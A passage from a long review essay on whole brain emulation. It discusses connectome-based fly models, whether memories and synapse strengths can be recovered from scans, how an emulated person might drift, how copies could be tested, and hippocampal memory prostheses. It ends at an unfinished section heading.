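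Some of the errors have clear causes. Neurons in the model fire only when something drives them, so inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing. In a real brain, many neurons fire all the time. One cell type, Phantom, triggers feeding in living flies, possibly by inhibiting a neuron that normally suppresses feeding. The model cannot reproduce this. Another type, Usnea, matters for feeding in flies but seemed irrelevant in the model. The team suspected that Usnea acts through neuropeptides, so they suppressed a gene it needs to make them, and the flies behaved as if Usnea had stopped working.

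The model also omits gap junctions, neuromodulation, the shapes of neurons, internal states such as hunger, and all learning. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain with its normal background activity.

### Training the unknown numbers on a task

Giving every synapse the same strength is a crude way to fill in missing data. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) let the strengths differ between cell types and found them by training the model on a visual task. Their model covers the pathways that detect motion, with 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Because the fly's visual system repeats the same small unit many times, they could piece together a local patch of wiring from several reconstructions and repeat it across 721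 columns.

The wiring left 734 numbers unknown. Each cell type needed a resting voltage and a time constant, which sets how fast it responds, and each connection between two types needed a strength per synapse. To find them, the team relied on knowing what the circuit is for:

1. They played film clips to the model's light-sensing cells.
2. A small decoding network read the activity of the model's neurons and estimated the direction and speed of motion at each point in the scene. It saw only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself.
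3. An algorithm compared the estimates with the true motion and adjusted the 734 numbers, along with the decoder, to reduce the error.
4. They repeated this many times, as engineers do with any neural network.

No recordings of neural activity went into the training, so comparing the model with recordings is a fair test. The team trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Neurons in the fly's visual system tend to respond more strongly either to brightening or to dimming. Experimenters have established the preference of 32 cell types, and the median prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that the cells called T4 detect the motion of bright edges and those called T5 the motion of dark ones.

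Lappalainen and colleagues then removed one part of the model at a time. With the real wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the model still correctly predicted the preferences for brightening or dimming, but it poorly predicted which direction of motion each motion detector responds to most. When they trained the model with only a coarse map of which cell types connect, its predictions were poor overall. Wiring and synapse signs therefore determine much of what the circuit does, but not all of it.

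Training did not always produce the fly's own solution either. In living flies, T4c cells detect upward motion. Among the 50 trained versions, the T4c cells preferred upward motion in some, preferred downward motion in others, and had no preference in the rest. The average task errors for these groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The correct group's error was less than half a percent below the next group's, so a researcher who didn't already know the answer would have had to rely on that small margin.

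Better measurements could make the task less important. In a separate test, the team built artificial networks, simulated scans of them, and tried to reconstruct their activity from the scans and the task. When neurons had only 10% of the possible connections, the copy's activity had a correlation of 0.85 with the original's. At 80%, the correlation fell to 0.38, because many more settings could solve the same task. If the scan also gave a rough estimate of each connection's strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the network was.

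### The embodied fly of March 2026

In March 2026, a video of a virtual fly attracted a lot of attention online. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust from its antennae, then walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is the company's own account of how it combined existing models. The brain model is by Shiu and colleagues, and Philip Shiu is on the Eon team. The visual system is by Lappalainen and colleagues. The body is NeuroMechFly, which another group built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Its 87 joints move in a physics simulator.

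The combined model advances the brain and body in steps of 15 milliseconds. In each step, the software turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, so sugar on a leg activates taste neurons and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. It then runs the brain model, reads the activity of a few output neurons, and moves the body. The movement changes what the fly senses in the next step.

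A living fly controls its body through more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon uses only a handful of output neurons. DNa01 and DNa02 steer, oDN1 sets the forward speed, a few others start grooming, and MN9 starts feeding. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body.

These neurons adjust separate software controllers that move the legs. The team had adapted the controllers from NeuroMechFly, and the controllers had learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon Systems compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but only the steering comes from the copied brain. In a living fly, much of the circuitry that drives the legs is in the nerve cord, which Eon's model lacks, although a complete map of a fly's brain and nerve cord now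 exists.

Vision contributes even less. The company feeds the visual model's activity into the brain model but calls it "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. The fly finds the banana by following taste cues that viewers cannot see. Neurons that detect an approaching object activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the team has not yet connected the escape neurons to the body.

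Eon lists many limits. The simulated neurons are simple, and their transmitters are inferred from images. Hunger, hormones, learning and most other internal states are largely missing. Fifteen milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. Eon says the results do not prove that structure alone can produce everything a fly does, and it expects a wider range of behaviour to need more learning and more functional data.

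Feeding and grooming had already appeared in the brain model without a body. Eon took the useful step of adding a loop in which the brain's output changes its next input. But the company reports no run with shuffled wiring, so nobody can tell how much of the fly's behaviour depends on the connectome.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues built their digital sphinx, a worm's connectome connected to a virtual fly's body, as a warning about models of this kind. They took 148 measurements of the fly's posture and movement and fed them, in random combinations, into the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They left the worm's wiring unchanged and trained only an artificial network that turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs, rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies. They argue that a random network could have replaced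 the worm's connectome and worked equally well.

The journal *eLife* published the paper in August 2026 with three reviews. The reviewers accepted the warning but had reservations about the argument. One pointed out that the team had never tried a random network or shuffled the worm's wiring, so their main explanation was untested. The same reviewer added that Eon had announced its fly without a scientific paper or code, which left the team arguing against a poorly defined target. The other two noted that worms also move rhythmically, and that the trained network might have used a real rhythm from the worm's circuits.

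Another reviewer asked how the team could have recognised a meaningless model if they had used a fly's brain and connected its senses properly. Shiu and colleagues had already used two suitable tests. They shuffled the wiring to see whether the result disappeared, and they used the model to predict the effects of switching particular neurons on or off in living flies. Lifelike walking is much weaker evidence than either test, because a trained controller can produce it. In 2025 Pugliese and colleagues, including Brunton and Tuthill, who had helped build the sphinx, used connectome simulations to identify a circuit in the fly that generates its walking rhythm.

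### How much did the builders have to understand?

Each team used some functional understanding, but for different purposes.

| Model | What replaced the missing measurements | What its builders had to know about function |
|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | Fitting to recordings of neural activity | Which functional group each neuron belongs to |
| Shiu and colleagues | One synapse strength for the whole brain | Which neurons taste sugar, and how strongly sugar should drive MN9 |
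| Lappalainen and colleagues | Training on film clips | That the circuit detects motion |
| Eon Systems | Trained walking controllers and links set by hand | What each chosen output neuron makes a fly do |

The model by Shiu and colleagues comes closest to copying without understanding. Its builders had to know which neurons detect sugar and which move the mouth, but they didn't have to explain how a taste leads to a movement. The wiring provided those steps, including some that nobody had suspected. Anyone who builds an emulation with a body will need similar knowledge of its inputs and outputs, just as someone copying a computer has to know where to plug in the keyboard and screen.

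Lappalainen and colleagues needed to know more about the circuit's function, which they used to make up for measurements they didn't have. If somebody measured the 734 numbers directly, there would be no need to train the model on a task. For now, the method works only where researchers know what a circuit does. The result fits Hayworth's forecast that the first emulations will rely on knowledge of function, but it doesn't show that they must, because here that knowledge only substituted for missing data.

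In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil and colleagues (2024) propose collecting such data. An effectome would record how strongly each neuron affects every other neuron, which experimenters could measure by activating some neurons and recording the responses of others. A fly's brain has about 20 billion possible pairs of neurons, but only about 0.01% of them share a synapse. Using a connectome to choose which pairs to test could therefore reduce the work ten-thousandfold. This assumes that neurons without a shared synapse have little direct effect on each other. Randi and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption often fails in worms, and nobody knows how often it fails in flies.

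None of the fly models can learn while running. Lappalainen and colleagues' model stops changing after training, and Shiu and colleagues' simulations last one second. These are at best frozen emulations, as defined earlier, and their success gives almost no evidence about whether a copied brain could form a memory or stay stable for a day.

### What is missing for fish, mice and people

Larval zebrafish may be the best next step. They are transparent and have about 100,000 neurons, which fire spikes as a mammal's do. For the ZAPBench dataset, Lueckmann and colleagues recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish over two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected a connectome of the same fish within about a year. Modellers need both wiring and activity from a single animal to learn how wiring determines activity, and they very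 rarely have both. But the recording has only about one image per second, roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons.

In mice, researchers have recorded up to a million neurons at once (about 1% of the brain), but only twice a second. To see individual spikes, they can follow a few thousand neurons with electrodes, or about 300 with proteins that glow as the voltage changes. The mouse brain also contains at least 500 peptides, and researchers have sensors for only a few.

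The map of the mouse brain's wiring is also far from complete. The largest dense reconstruction covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have corrected only a small fraction of the neurons by hand. One current project aims to image up to ten cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3% of the brain, in five years with two very fast electron microscopes. Imaging the whole brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 of these microscopes. Detailed models of mouse cortex exist, but their builders inferred much of the wiring from statistical rules.

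Researchers have mapped very little of the human brain's wiring so far. The cubic millimetre of human cortex they have imaged contains about 16,000 neurons, and by the time of the 2025 report, people had fully corrected the reconstructions of only 104. Several groups have run simulations close to the size of a human brain on supercomputers to test whether the hardware can handle a model that large. These simulations don't copy anyone's brain, because nobody has a wiring map of a whole human brain.

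Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of mammal brains to stay sparse because of physical limits on seeing into living tissue, whereas researchers can slice and image a dead brain for as long as they like. The group therefore wants to study small animals in which both wiring and activity can be measured, and learn rules that predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. Modellers could then apply those rules to a scanned mouse brain, and eventually to a human one.

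The main risk is that the rules will not carry over to mammals. Most worm neurons don't spike, and the worm depends unusually heavily on signals outside its synapses, so it may be a poor guide. Fish are probably a better guide. If rules from fish worked in mice, modellers could build most of a mouse's brain from a scan, without recording every neuron or knowing what every circuit is for.

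## Would an early emulation be a particular person?

An emulation might meet at least three standards: it behaves like a normal human, it can do a particular person's job, or it remains that person over years. It could meet the first without resembling anyone in particular. It could also resemble its original for a week and then slowly turn into somebody else.

Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion, social role-fit, is close to the second standard. The emulation must fill some human role, such as a job, and be accepted in it. In the limiting case it passes a personalised Turing test, in which people who knew the original cannot tell whether she or the emulation is answering. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Randal Koene on whole brain emulation*, used the same criterion to set aside questions about consciousness. The third standard depends on learning. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by how long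 they can go on learning (not at all, for seconds, for days or for years) and by how much of a personality emerges from the simulated activity. Tests of behaviour and memory cannot settle the philosophical question of whether the emulation would be the original person surviving or only someone very like her.

| Standard | Information about the individual | How long the likeness must last |
|---|---|---|
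| Works like some human | None | No likeness needed, but the emulation must learn as people do |
| Does this person's job | The wiring and synapse strengths that hold her skills and memories, and perhaps some molecular detail | As little as a working day, if her employer can restart the copy |
| Stays this person over years | All of the above, and any molecular differences that affect how her brain learns | Years |

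An emulation could meet a later standard without meeting an earlier one. If a copy of an accountant cannot learn, it might still manage an hour of her work but fail the first standard.

### How much do brains of one species differ?

The best measurements come from flies. In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared FlyWire, the connectome behind the model by Shiu and colleagues, with a partial connectome from another female fly. They wanted to know whether one fly's wiring represents the species or is unique, like a "snowflake". Nearly all the neurons in the partial map had a counterpart of similar shape in FlyWire. But the team could not reliably re-identify about a third of the cell types that researchers had proposed from the partial map.

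Strong connections were mostly the same in both flies. A preprint of the work, *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, gives the rule of thumb that a connection is very likely to recur in another fly if it has more than ten synapses or supplies over 1% of the receiving cell's input. The number of synapses in a connection was "surprisingly variable" between animals and within a single animal.

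Some of the largest differences were in the mushroom body, which flies need for learning and memory. Its most common cell type was almost twice as numerous in one fly as in the other. According to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, some of the connections there looked close to random, though researchers have since found some order in them.

Flies have what Schons calls idiosyncratic "personalities", but nobody yet knows which differences in wiring matter to them. Strong connections may make a fly a fly, but that doesn't mean all the rest make it an individual. If synapse counts vary within one animal, some of the variation is probably noise with no bearing on character, and some comes from mistakes in the reconstructions. Builders of a generic fly could ignore most of these differences, while builders of one particular fly would have to copy them all to be safe. Human brains can't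 be compared in this way until there are at least two large human connectomes.

### Can a scan show how strong a synapse is?

If a person's memories are stored partly in the strengths of her synapses, copying her wiring alone won't reproduce them. A scan shows the size of each synapse, so modellers need to know whether they can estimate strength from size.

In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), Holler, Köstinger and colleagues tested this in slices of mouse cortex. They recorded from pairs of connected pyramidal neurons, the cortex's main excitatory cells, and measured how strongly one responded when the other fired. They then used light and electron microscopes to examine every possible contact between the two. The strength of the connection increased linearly with the size of the synapses.

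Earlier results had been less encouraging. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* describes recordings by Markram and colleagues from pairs of connected cells in rats. The responses varied 20-fold but depended only weakly on how many synapses joined the two cells. Simulations suggested that the synapses differed mainly in how likely they were to release neurotransmitter. However, the stain obscured the details of each synapse, so the team could not check whether synapse size explained some of the variation.

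The result from Holler and colleagues is encouraging for person-specific emulation, because Lappalainen and colleagues' tests on artificial networks showed how much even rough estimates of strength can help. But Holler's team studied only one kind of connection in one part of the mouse brain. They also found that a synapse has at least 2.7 release sites on average, so it can release several packets of neurotransmitter at once. In the University of Zurich's announcement, co-author Kevan Martin says this lets synapses regulate their strength more dynamically than people had thought. A scan may therefore show a synapse's typical strength but not how it changes during a burst of spikes. Modellers would have to learn that from living tissue and apply it to every synapse of the same type.

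Molecular state is harder to recover, because even expansion microscopy shows only the proteins that the builders chose to label. They could recover inherited differences more easily, from the DNA in any of the person's cells.

### Are memories in the structure at all?

Long-term memories don't depend on continuous brain activity. In some operations, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and *Structural brain preservation* reports that long-term memory and personality survive without major harm. Short-term memory more likely depends on temporary states of cells. If so, an emulation would wake with no memory of the moments before the original brain stopped.

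In one study, worms that had learned something still remembered it after being frozen and revived. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* notes that the study was by one of its own authors and that no other group has repeated it. The revived worms kept their molecules as well as their wiring, whereas an emulation would have only what the scan recorded.

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024 who had either published on the physical basis of memory or submitted work to a computational neuroscience conference. Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synapse strengths, not molecular details. But a majority also thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules,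 information that an ordinary electron microscope scan would not supply.

The researchers then described a brain that somebody had preserved perfectly, by fixing it chemically and storing it at very low temperature, and asked for probabilities. These were the median answers:

| What would be possible in theory | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Decoding at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain | 41% |
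| An emulation with the original animal's memories, using its brain structure and recordings from other animals of the species | 40% |
| The same, but using recordings from the animal itself | 62% |

The answers behind the first figure clustered around 10% and 75%. The second figure is oddly high. A structure that preserves enough for a full emulation must also preserve some memories, so respondents should have rated emulation clearly less likely than decoding. The extra recordings from other animals may explain part of this. Some respondents described their own answers as "wild speculation". Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the others replied to the invitation. The specialists were less optimistic about decoding memories, at 30% against 50%, though the difference was not statistically significant.

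The median respondent gave a 50% chance of an emulated worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, far later than Schons's optimistic date. The survey shows that many neuroscientists take seriously the idea that memory is stored in the brain's structure, but few would be surprised if an electron microscope scan missed something essential.

### A person who drifts

If the scan succeeds and the emulation wakes up with the right memories, its resemblance to the original then depends on its update rules. Errors in these rules would show up at different times, depending on the speed of the process they affect. Errors over the first few milliseconds, which make neurons fire too readily or not enough, will probably cause a seizure or silence almost immediately. Errors over the next few seconds may make the emulation lose track of a sentence. Errors in modeling changes that take minutes to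 hours would make it hard for the emulation to remember the morning's conversation. Errors in modeling the growth and loss of synapses might not show for weeks, and by then the emulation could have a history of its own that nobody can check against the original's.

The 2026 memo on LessWrong argues that the fast processes are fairly robust and the slow ones are fragile. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. But antidepressants change how people process emotions, benzodiazepines impair their ability to form memories, and lack of sleep disrupts how they store them. Even a tiny inherited difference can matter. Linssen and Koene give the example of COMT, a gene whose protein breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. A common variant is associated with better working memory.

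The memo infers from this that an emulation with slightly wrong update rules would still be coherent. It would begin as a recognisable person, but its learning, emotional control and personality would then change, much as somebody's might after years on a drug. The memo also allows for a worse outcome, in which the errors push the emulation into states that no living brain could reach.

The contrast between fast and slow is less sharp than this suggests. Antidepressants and benzodiazepines affect ordinary signalling as well as learning, and people with brain injuries recover partly by relearning, which requires working update rules. The drug comparison may also be too reassuring, because an emulation may lack the mechanisms that help a brain adjust to a drug.

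How much this matters depends on whether errors accumulate. Suppose the rules strengthen a group of synapses by 0.1% too much every day. If nothing corrects the error, the synapses will be about 44% too strong after a year. If another process removes a tenth of the accumulated error each day, the excess will level off at about 1%. Real brains have such corrective processes. In the fly's mushroom body, Schlegel and colleagues found evidence that total excitatory input adjusts while its ratio to inhibitory input stays the same. An emulation that included the processes maintaining this balance could tolerate less accurate learning rules elsewhere.

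Corrective processes keep a brain healthy, but an emulation could stay healthy without remaining the same person. For example, its activity levels could be normal while it became, month by month, more cautious than its original would have.

### What a frozen emulation could do

Good update rules will be hard to get. Scanning destroys the tissue, so researchers cannot watch a given synapse change over a week. They would have to grow or keep living neurons of a known type, put them into a known state, give them known inputs, and measure their state later. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million by the memo's estimate, but nobody knows whether a million would be enough. A project could therefore have a finished scan and good models of fast activity years before it had reliable rules for learning, and the obvious thing to run at that point would be a frozen emulation.

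A fully frozen emulation would have some form of short-term memory, because the activity of its neurons still carries information from one moment to the next. Some people with damage to the hippocampus can hold a conversation and forget it minutes later. The emulation would be more impaired than these patients, who can still learn new skills.

The most likely first users are neuroscientists, who could apply a simulated drug, observe every neuron, then return to the saved state and try a different dose. Other suitable jobs are short and start from the same point every time, such as judging whether a sentence sounds natural or giving a first reaction to a design. For longer work, the emulation could leave notes for its next run. But if it stayed coherent for five minutes and needed two to read the notes, it would lose 40% of its working time, and more as the notes grew. Whether anyone would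 pay for such work also depends on running costs.

A model can also be "frozen" to different degrees. Zanichelli and colleagues rank models from those that are completely static, to those whose synapses change strength briefly, to those with more lasting changes in strength, to those in which connections grow and disappear. A model near the middle of this scale might learn properly for a day and go wrong only over weeks. Its operators could restore the saved copy every night, which would erase the day's drift along with its memories. A restored copy of the accountant could then do a full day's work that meets the second standard, but she would need a longer briefing every morning as her knowledge of her clients went out of date.

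### Testing a copy when the original is gone

The builders can't compare the emulation with the original brain, so they would have to collect evidence from that brain beforehand or find tests that don't require it.

Linssen and Koene propose giving the same tests to the person and then to the emulation. Some would measure neural activity, such as how often neurons fire and how closely their spikes coincide, though in people there will be few recordings for comparison. Others would be standard psychological tests of memory, planning, language and attention. A third group would be specific to the person, covering her professional skills and private memories. The emulation should match the person's profile rather than score high, so if she was dyslexic, it should be too.

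They also advise checking how consistent the tests are. If the person takes each test twice before the scan, the emulation's results should differ from hers by little more than her two results differ from each other. Linssen and Koene suggest testing the emulation soon after it starts, because losing a biological body might change anyone's goals and personality, and later differences would be hard to interpret.

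Private memories make the best test of the second standard. Linssen and Koene note that reconstructions miss some synapses, and that if memories depend on them, the gaps could appear as amnesia. Before the scan, the person could record and seal answers to questions about events that nobody wrote down or photographed. A model that had only learned her style from her diaries would have to guess the answers. Friends could also run the personalised Turing test, but such a model could fool a friend more easily than it could guess the sealed answers.

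The builders could find some faults without comparing the emulation to the original. For example, if the simulation's time steps are too long, neurons can fire together when they shouldn't, and the problem shrinks as the steps get shorter. The builders can check for such faults by running the same emulation with shorter steps or more precise numbers. If its behaviour changes, the coarser version was not good enough.

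Animals would allow a cleaner experiment. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues expect that emulations will allow a direct test of whether an animal's memories are stored in its brain's structure. Researchers could train some mice to turn left in a maze and others to turn right, scan them all, and have the emulations tested by people who don't know how each mouse was trained. If ten out of ten emulations took the turn their originals had learned, the odds of that happening by luck would be about one in a thousand. This would be far stronger evidence than fluent behaviour, because an emulation of a generic mouse could match the original's training only by chance.

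None of these tests can show whether an emulation meets the third standard. Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient, and the original is no longer alive to show how she would have changed over the next ten years. Researchers could compare a hundred emulated mice with a hundred living ones to see whether they age and learn alike. This would reveal whether the update rules made all the emulations more anxious, but not whether a particular emulation had developed as its original would have.

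### Would a generic brain be easier?

The fly comparisons give some support to Schons's forecast that pooled data will produce a generic emulation first, because the strongest connections recur from fly to fly and so reflect a shared plan. A generic emulation also avoids the hardest tests, since it has no original to match.

Hanson (2016) thinks a generic brain would be harder to make than a copy of a particular one. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, an exchange on the Extropy mailing list, he compares the task to extracting a clean, general financial program from dozens of old ones. The old programs all do similar work, but each is tangled, and only the machine code survives. Anyone can run a copy of one of them, but producing the general program would be very difficult.

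Rafal Smigrodzki, another contributor to the list, replied that a brain, unlike software written line by line, organises itself from a fairly small number of principles, and that most of its detail is learned. He concluded that builders who knew the principles could grow a generic mind without untangling anyone's existing one. Hanson answered that software that learns from data can be just as tangled, and that nobody knows whether the brain's principles are few or whether they would work without a great deal of other detail.

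A further problem with Smigrodzki's route is that a brain grown from principles would have to learn everything an adult knows, so its update rules would need to work for years before it was useful. A person's scan already contains the results of that learning, along with settings that have worked together. Combining settings from different brains could break a circuit that functions only if, for example, two numbers multiply to 12. One brain might have 2 and 6 and another 6 and 2, and both would function, but their average is 4 and 4, which gives 16. Similarly, if the input to a fly's mushroom body adjusts to keep a balance, a modeller who combined one fly's cell numbers with another fly's connection strengths could easily upset that balance.

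Hanson therefore has the better argument if "generic" means a mind designed from general principles or averaged from many brains. Schons may still be right about the first emulation to run, because builders can pool data from many brains without averaging their wiring. The fly model by Shiu and colleagues combines one female's wiring with neuron properties measured in other flies, and a human project would probably have to do the same. Such an emulation would start from one person's tested design, but it might lose some of her memories and much of her manner wherever her cells differed from the standard ones. The builders would have tried to copy her but made somebody else, who might still be able to work and learn.

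## Would usable parts of a brain come before a whole one?

Even a generic emulation needs nearly every part of a brain to work. Well before then, researchers may have good models of some parts and poor models, or none, of the rest. The 2026 essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful* makes the fullest argument that this will happen:

1. Features of the brain differ widely in how hard they are to measure and model.
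2. Progress will be gradual, and will reach the easier features sooner.
3. For a long time, therefore, researchers will be able to emulate some features of the brain but not all.
4. Some of these features are what make human brains so capable, so an emulation of them could be useful without the rest.

The essay's author thinks a whole emulation would be safe enough to be worth having, because it would be a human mind with human values. The author fears that AI companies will take the parts first and build something powerful without those values. On this view, solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem does harm. The forecast that usable parts will come first could be right even if this fear is misplaced.

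### How uneven is access to the brain?

Data about the brain are very uneven. *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, a proposal on the website of the writer Gwern, points out that most datasets record one kind of information per animal, so the recordings of single neurons come from one mouse, the brain waves from a second and the wiring from a third. Some regions have hardly any data from any animal. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, note that the cubic-millimetre pieces of cortex mapped so far leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. According to one reader of the essay, these structures contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and specialists carefully characterise about ten a year, a pace at which the job would take centuries.

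Some of this unevenness reflects what researchers chose to study. Once a brain is dead and fixed, a microscope can image slices from deep inside it as well as from the surface. A project that scanned a whole brain would get the wiring of every region at roughly the same time. Depth matters much more for recordings from living brains, and slow molecular changes are hard to measure in any region. The first emulations may therefore be partial mainly because they lack certain mechanisms, such as long-term learning, rather than certain regions.

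### Would progress be gradual?

In one scenario from the essay, usable parts would not come first, because a team would spend 95% of its time building a scanner, with no brain data at all, and then get everything at once. The essay calls this very unlikely, and the history of connectomes supports that. Researchers mapped a worm's connectome, then a fly's, and have so far mapped only small pieces of mouse and human brain.

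But gradual progress could produce whole small brains instead of parts of large ones. One reader suggested that a sensible project would emulate a fruit fly, then a mouse, then a small primate, and finally a human. The author replied that somebody else could take the emulated mouse's cortex, enlarge it many times and train it as an AI system. Nobody knows whether that would work, since a larger mouse cortex might just be better at what mice do.

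The author also argues that anyone able to copy a whole human brain could already have copied a small piece of cortex. This is hard to dispute, because a piece takes less scanning and computing. A copied piece could therefore exist before a copy of a whole brain, but it wouldn't necessarily be useful to anyone.

### A model of the mouse's visual cortex

A piece of cortex normally receives signals from the senses or from other regions, and its output matters only because other regions respond to it. To make a piece usable on its own, its builders have to supply realistic inputs and find some use for the outputs.

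Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, did this for vision. They showed films to 14 awake mice and recorded the activity of about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex. They then trained an artificial neural network to predict the activity from the films. The network has four modules:

- The perspective module uses eye tracking to work out what the mouse could see of the screen.
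- The modulation module takes in the mouse's running and the size of its pupils, because alertness and movement change how the visual cortex responds.
- The core, which is by far the most important, turns this information into a large set of visual features that change over time.
- The readout predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the core's features at one point in the picture.

The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. They then froze the core and fitted only the other three modules to each new mouse. For comparison, they trained complete models from scratch on each new mouse. They scored each model by how well its predictions correlated with the recordings, on a scale where a perfect model would score 1 given the noise in the neurons.

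| Test | Trained on one mouse | With the shared core |
|---|---|---|
| Recording needed to score 0.65 on new films, in all four mice | Over 60 minutes | Under 30 minutes |
| Recording needed to score 0.55 on drifting striped patches | Over 60 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Score on new films for a mouse with only 33 to 53 minutes of recording per session | 0.48 to 0.65 | 0.58 to 0.76 |

The striped patches are a demanding test because every part of the model had trained only on natural films. The model also predicted responses to moving dots and patterned noise, and its fitted parameters helped identify the anatomical types of neurons.

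The mouse in the last row belonged to MICrONS, a project that later sliced and mapped a cubic millimetre of its visual cortex. Nobody can record from that mouse again, but researchers can still run new images through the model. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes a study that did this to work out what the mapped neurons had responded to. So a model of only part of a brain is already useful, at least to neuroscientists.

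Wang and colleagues' model is a learned substitute for visual cortex, however, not a copy of it. They built its core from standard engineering components and copied no wiring. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the model simulates the visual cortex without emulating it. It also stops learning once its training ends. The core combines what eight mice had in common, and only the modules fitted afterwards are specific to an individual mouse.

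### A bridge across the hippocampus

A part can also get its inputs by staying connected to a living brain. The hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories, passes signals from a region called CA3 to one called CA1. A memory prosthesis records the spikes in CA3, predicts which spikes they should cause in CA1, and stimulates CA1 electrically to produce them. The surrounding brain provides the inputs and uses the results.

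Theodore Berger and colleagues first tried this in rats whose CA3–CA1 connection they had damaged with chemicals. According to the review *Memory Prosthesis*, the rats succeeded in over 90% of trials of a memory task with the device and in fewer than 50% without it. The device uses a model with the general form of a neuron, which converts incoming spikes into a changing voltage, adds noise and the after-effects of the cell's own recent spikes, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Its builders fit the details to recordings, without any map of the wiring. Researchers have since fitted such models to eight people with epilepsy, and *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* reports that the models accurately predicted CA1's spikes from CA3's.

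Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding*, tested a simpler version in 14 people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons:

1. Each patient did about 150 trials of a picture-matching task while the electrodes recorded. The pictures showed animals, buildings, plants, tools or vehicles.
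2. For each patient and category, software found a four-second pattern of activity that went with that kind of picture. It then removed whatever the five patterns had in common.
3. In a later session, the researchers played the matching pattern into the patient's hippocampus as each picture appeared.
4. A recognition test afterwards measured which pictures the patient remembered.

Stimulation significantly changed memory in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, improving it in about 15% and worsening it in 7% or 8%. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, memory changed in 37.9% of the combinations, with more than four improvements for every decline. The researchers say that their patterns were not very accurate. They also tried random stimulation on only five patients and in a limited number of trials, so this experiment alone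 can't show how much of the benefit came from using the right pattern.

The fixed patterns are closer to a recording than to a working part. The earlier version, which calculates CA1's response from moment to moment, does replace the work of some tissue, but only a small piece. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* argues that a true prosthesis would have to replace the output of the whole hippocampus and its associated memory regions. No device comes close, and the recent review *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls memory prostheses "still largely exploratory".

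Researchers fit the human devices to each patient's own brain activity, but an experiment on rats suggests that a device fitted to one individual could also work for another. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, stimulation patterns derived from some rats improved the working memory of others that were new to the procedure. The task was simple, and this is a long way from transferring a memory of a particular event.

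### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Every part of these models is learned. A larger project would probably copy the circuits it could measure and train substitutes for the others. *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* proposes doing this for a whole brain. Each region would start as a neural network trained to reproduce the available data on it. Training would also adjust the links between regions until the whole model produced the right brain waves and, if possible, the right personality test results. As scans improved, realistic simulations would replace the trained networks one region at a time. To copy a particular person, the builders would start with a model trained on many brains and scan only the regions that best distinguish that person from other people.

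The essay's author thinks that gap-filling like this will produce something capable but less human. Training finds any settings that score well, and only a small fraction of useful settings are also human. The result might behave just like a person for 30 seconds, then gradually diverge as it learned from experience in ways that no human brain does. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an earlier discussion guide to Bostrom's book, raises the similar possibility that emulations could be humanlike at some tasks and alien in other respects.

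Some trained versions of Lappalainen and colleagues' model of fly vision did their task almost equally well with cells tuned to the wrong direction of motion. This is some evidence that a model can perform well without working the way the brain does. A human project would have many more unknown parameters, and a brain-wave recording or a personality test would narrow them down very little.

How far a hybrid departs from the brain depends on what its builders train it to match. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on recordings of neurons, and it stayed fairly accurate on images unlike any in its training. A substitute trained this way can be quite faithful, at least over seconds. But there are almost no recordings of how human synapses change over days, so builders would most likely train the learning mechanisms to make the emulation perform well. The hybrid would then be least human in how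 it learns, and its character would probably drift as a result.

### What a wiring map reveals about learning

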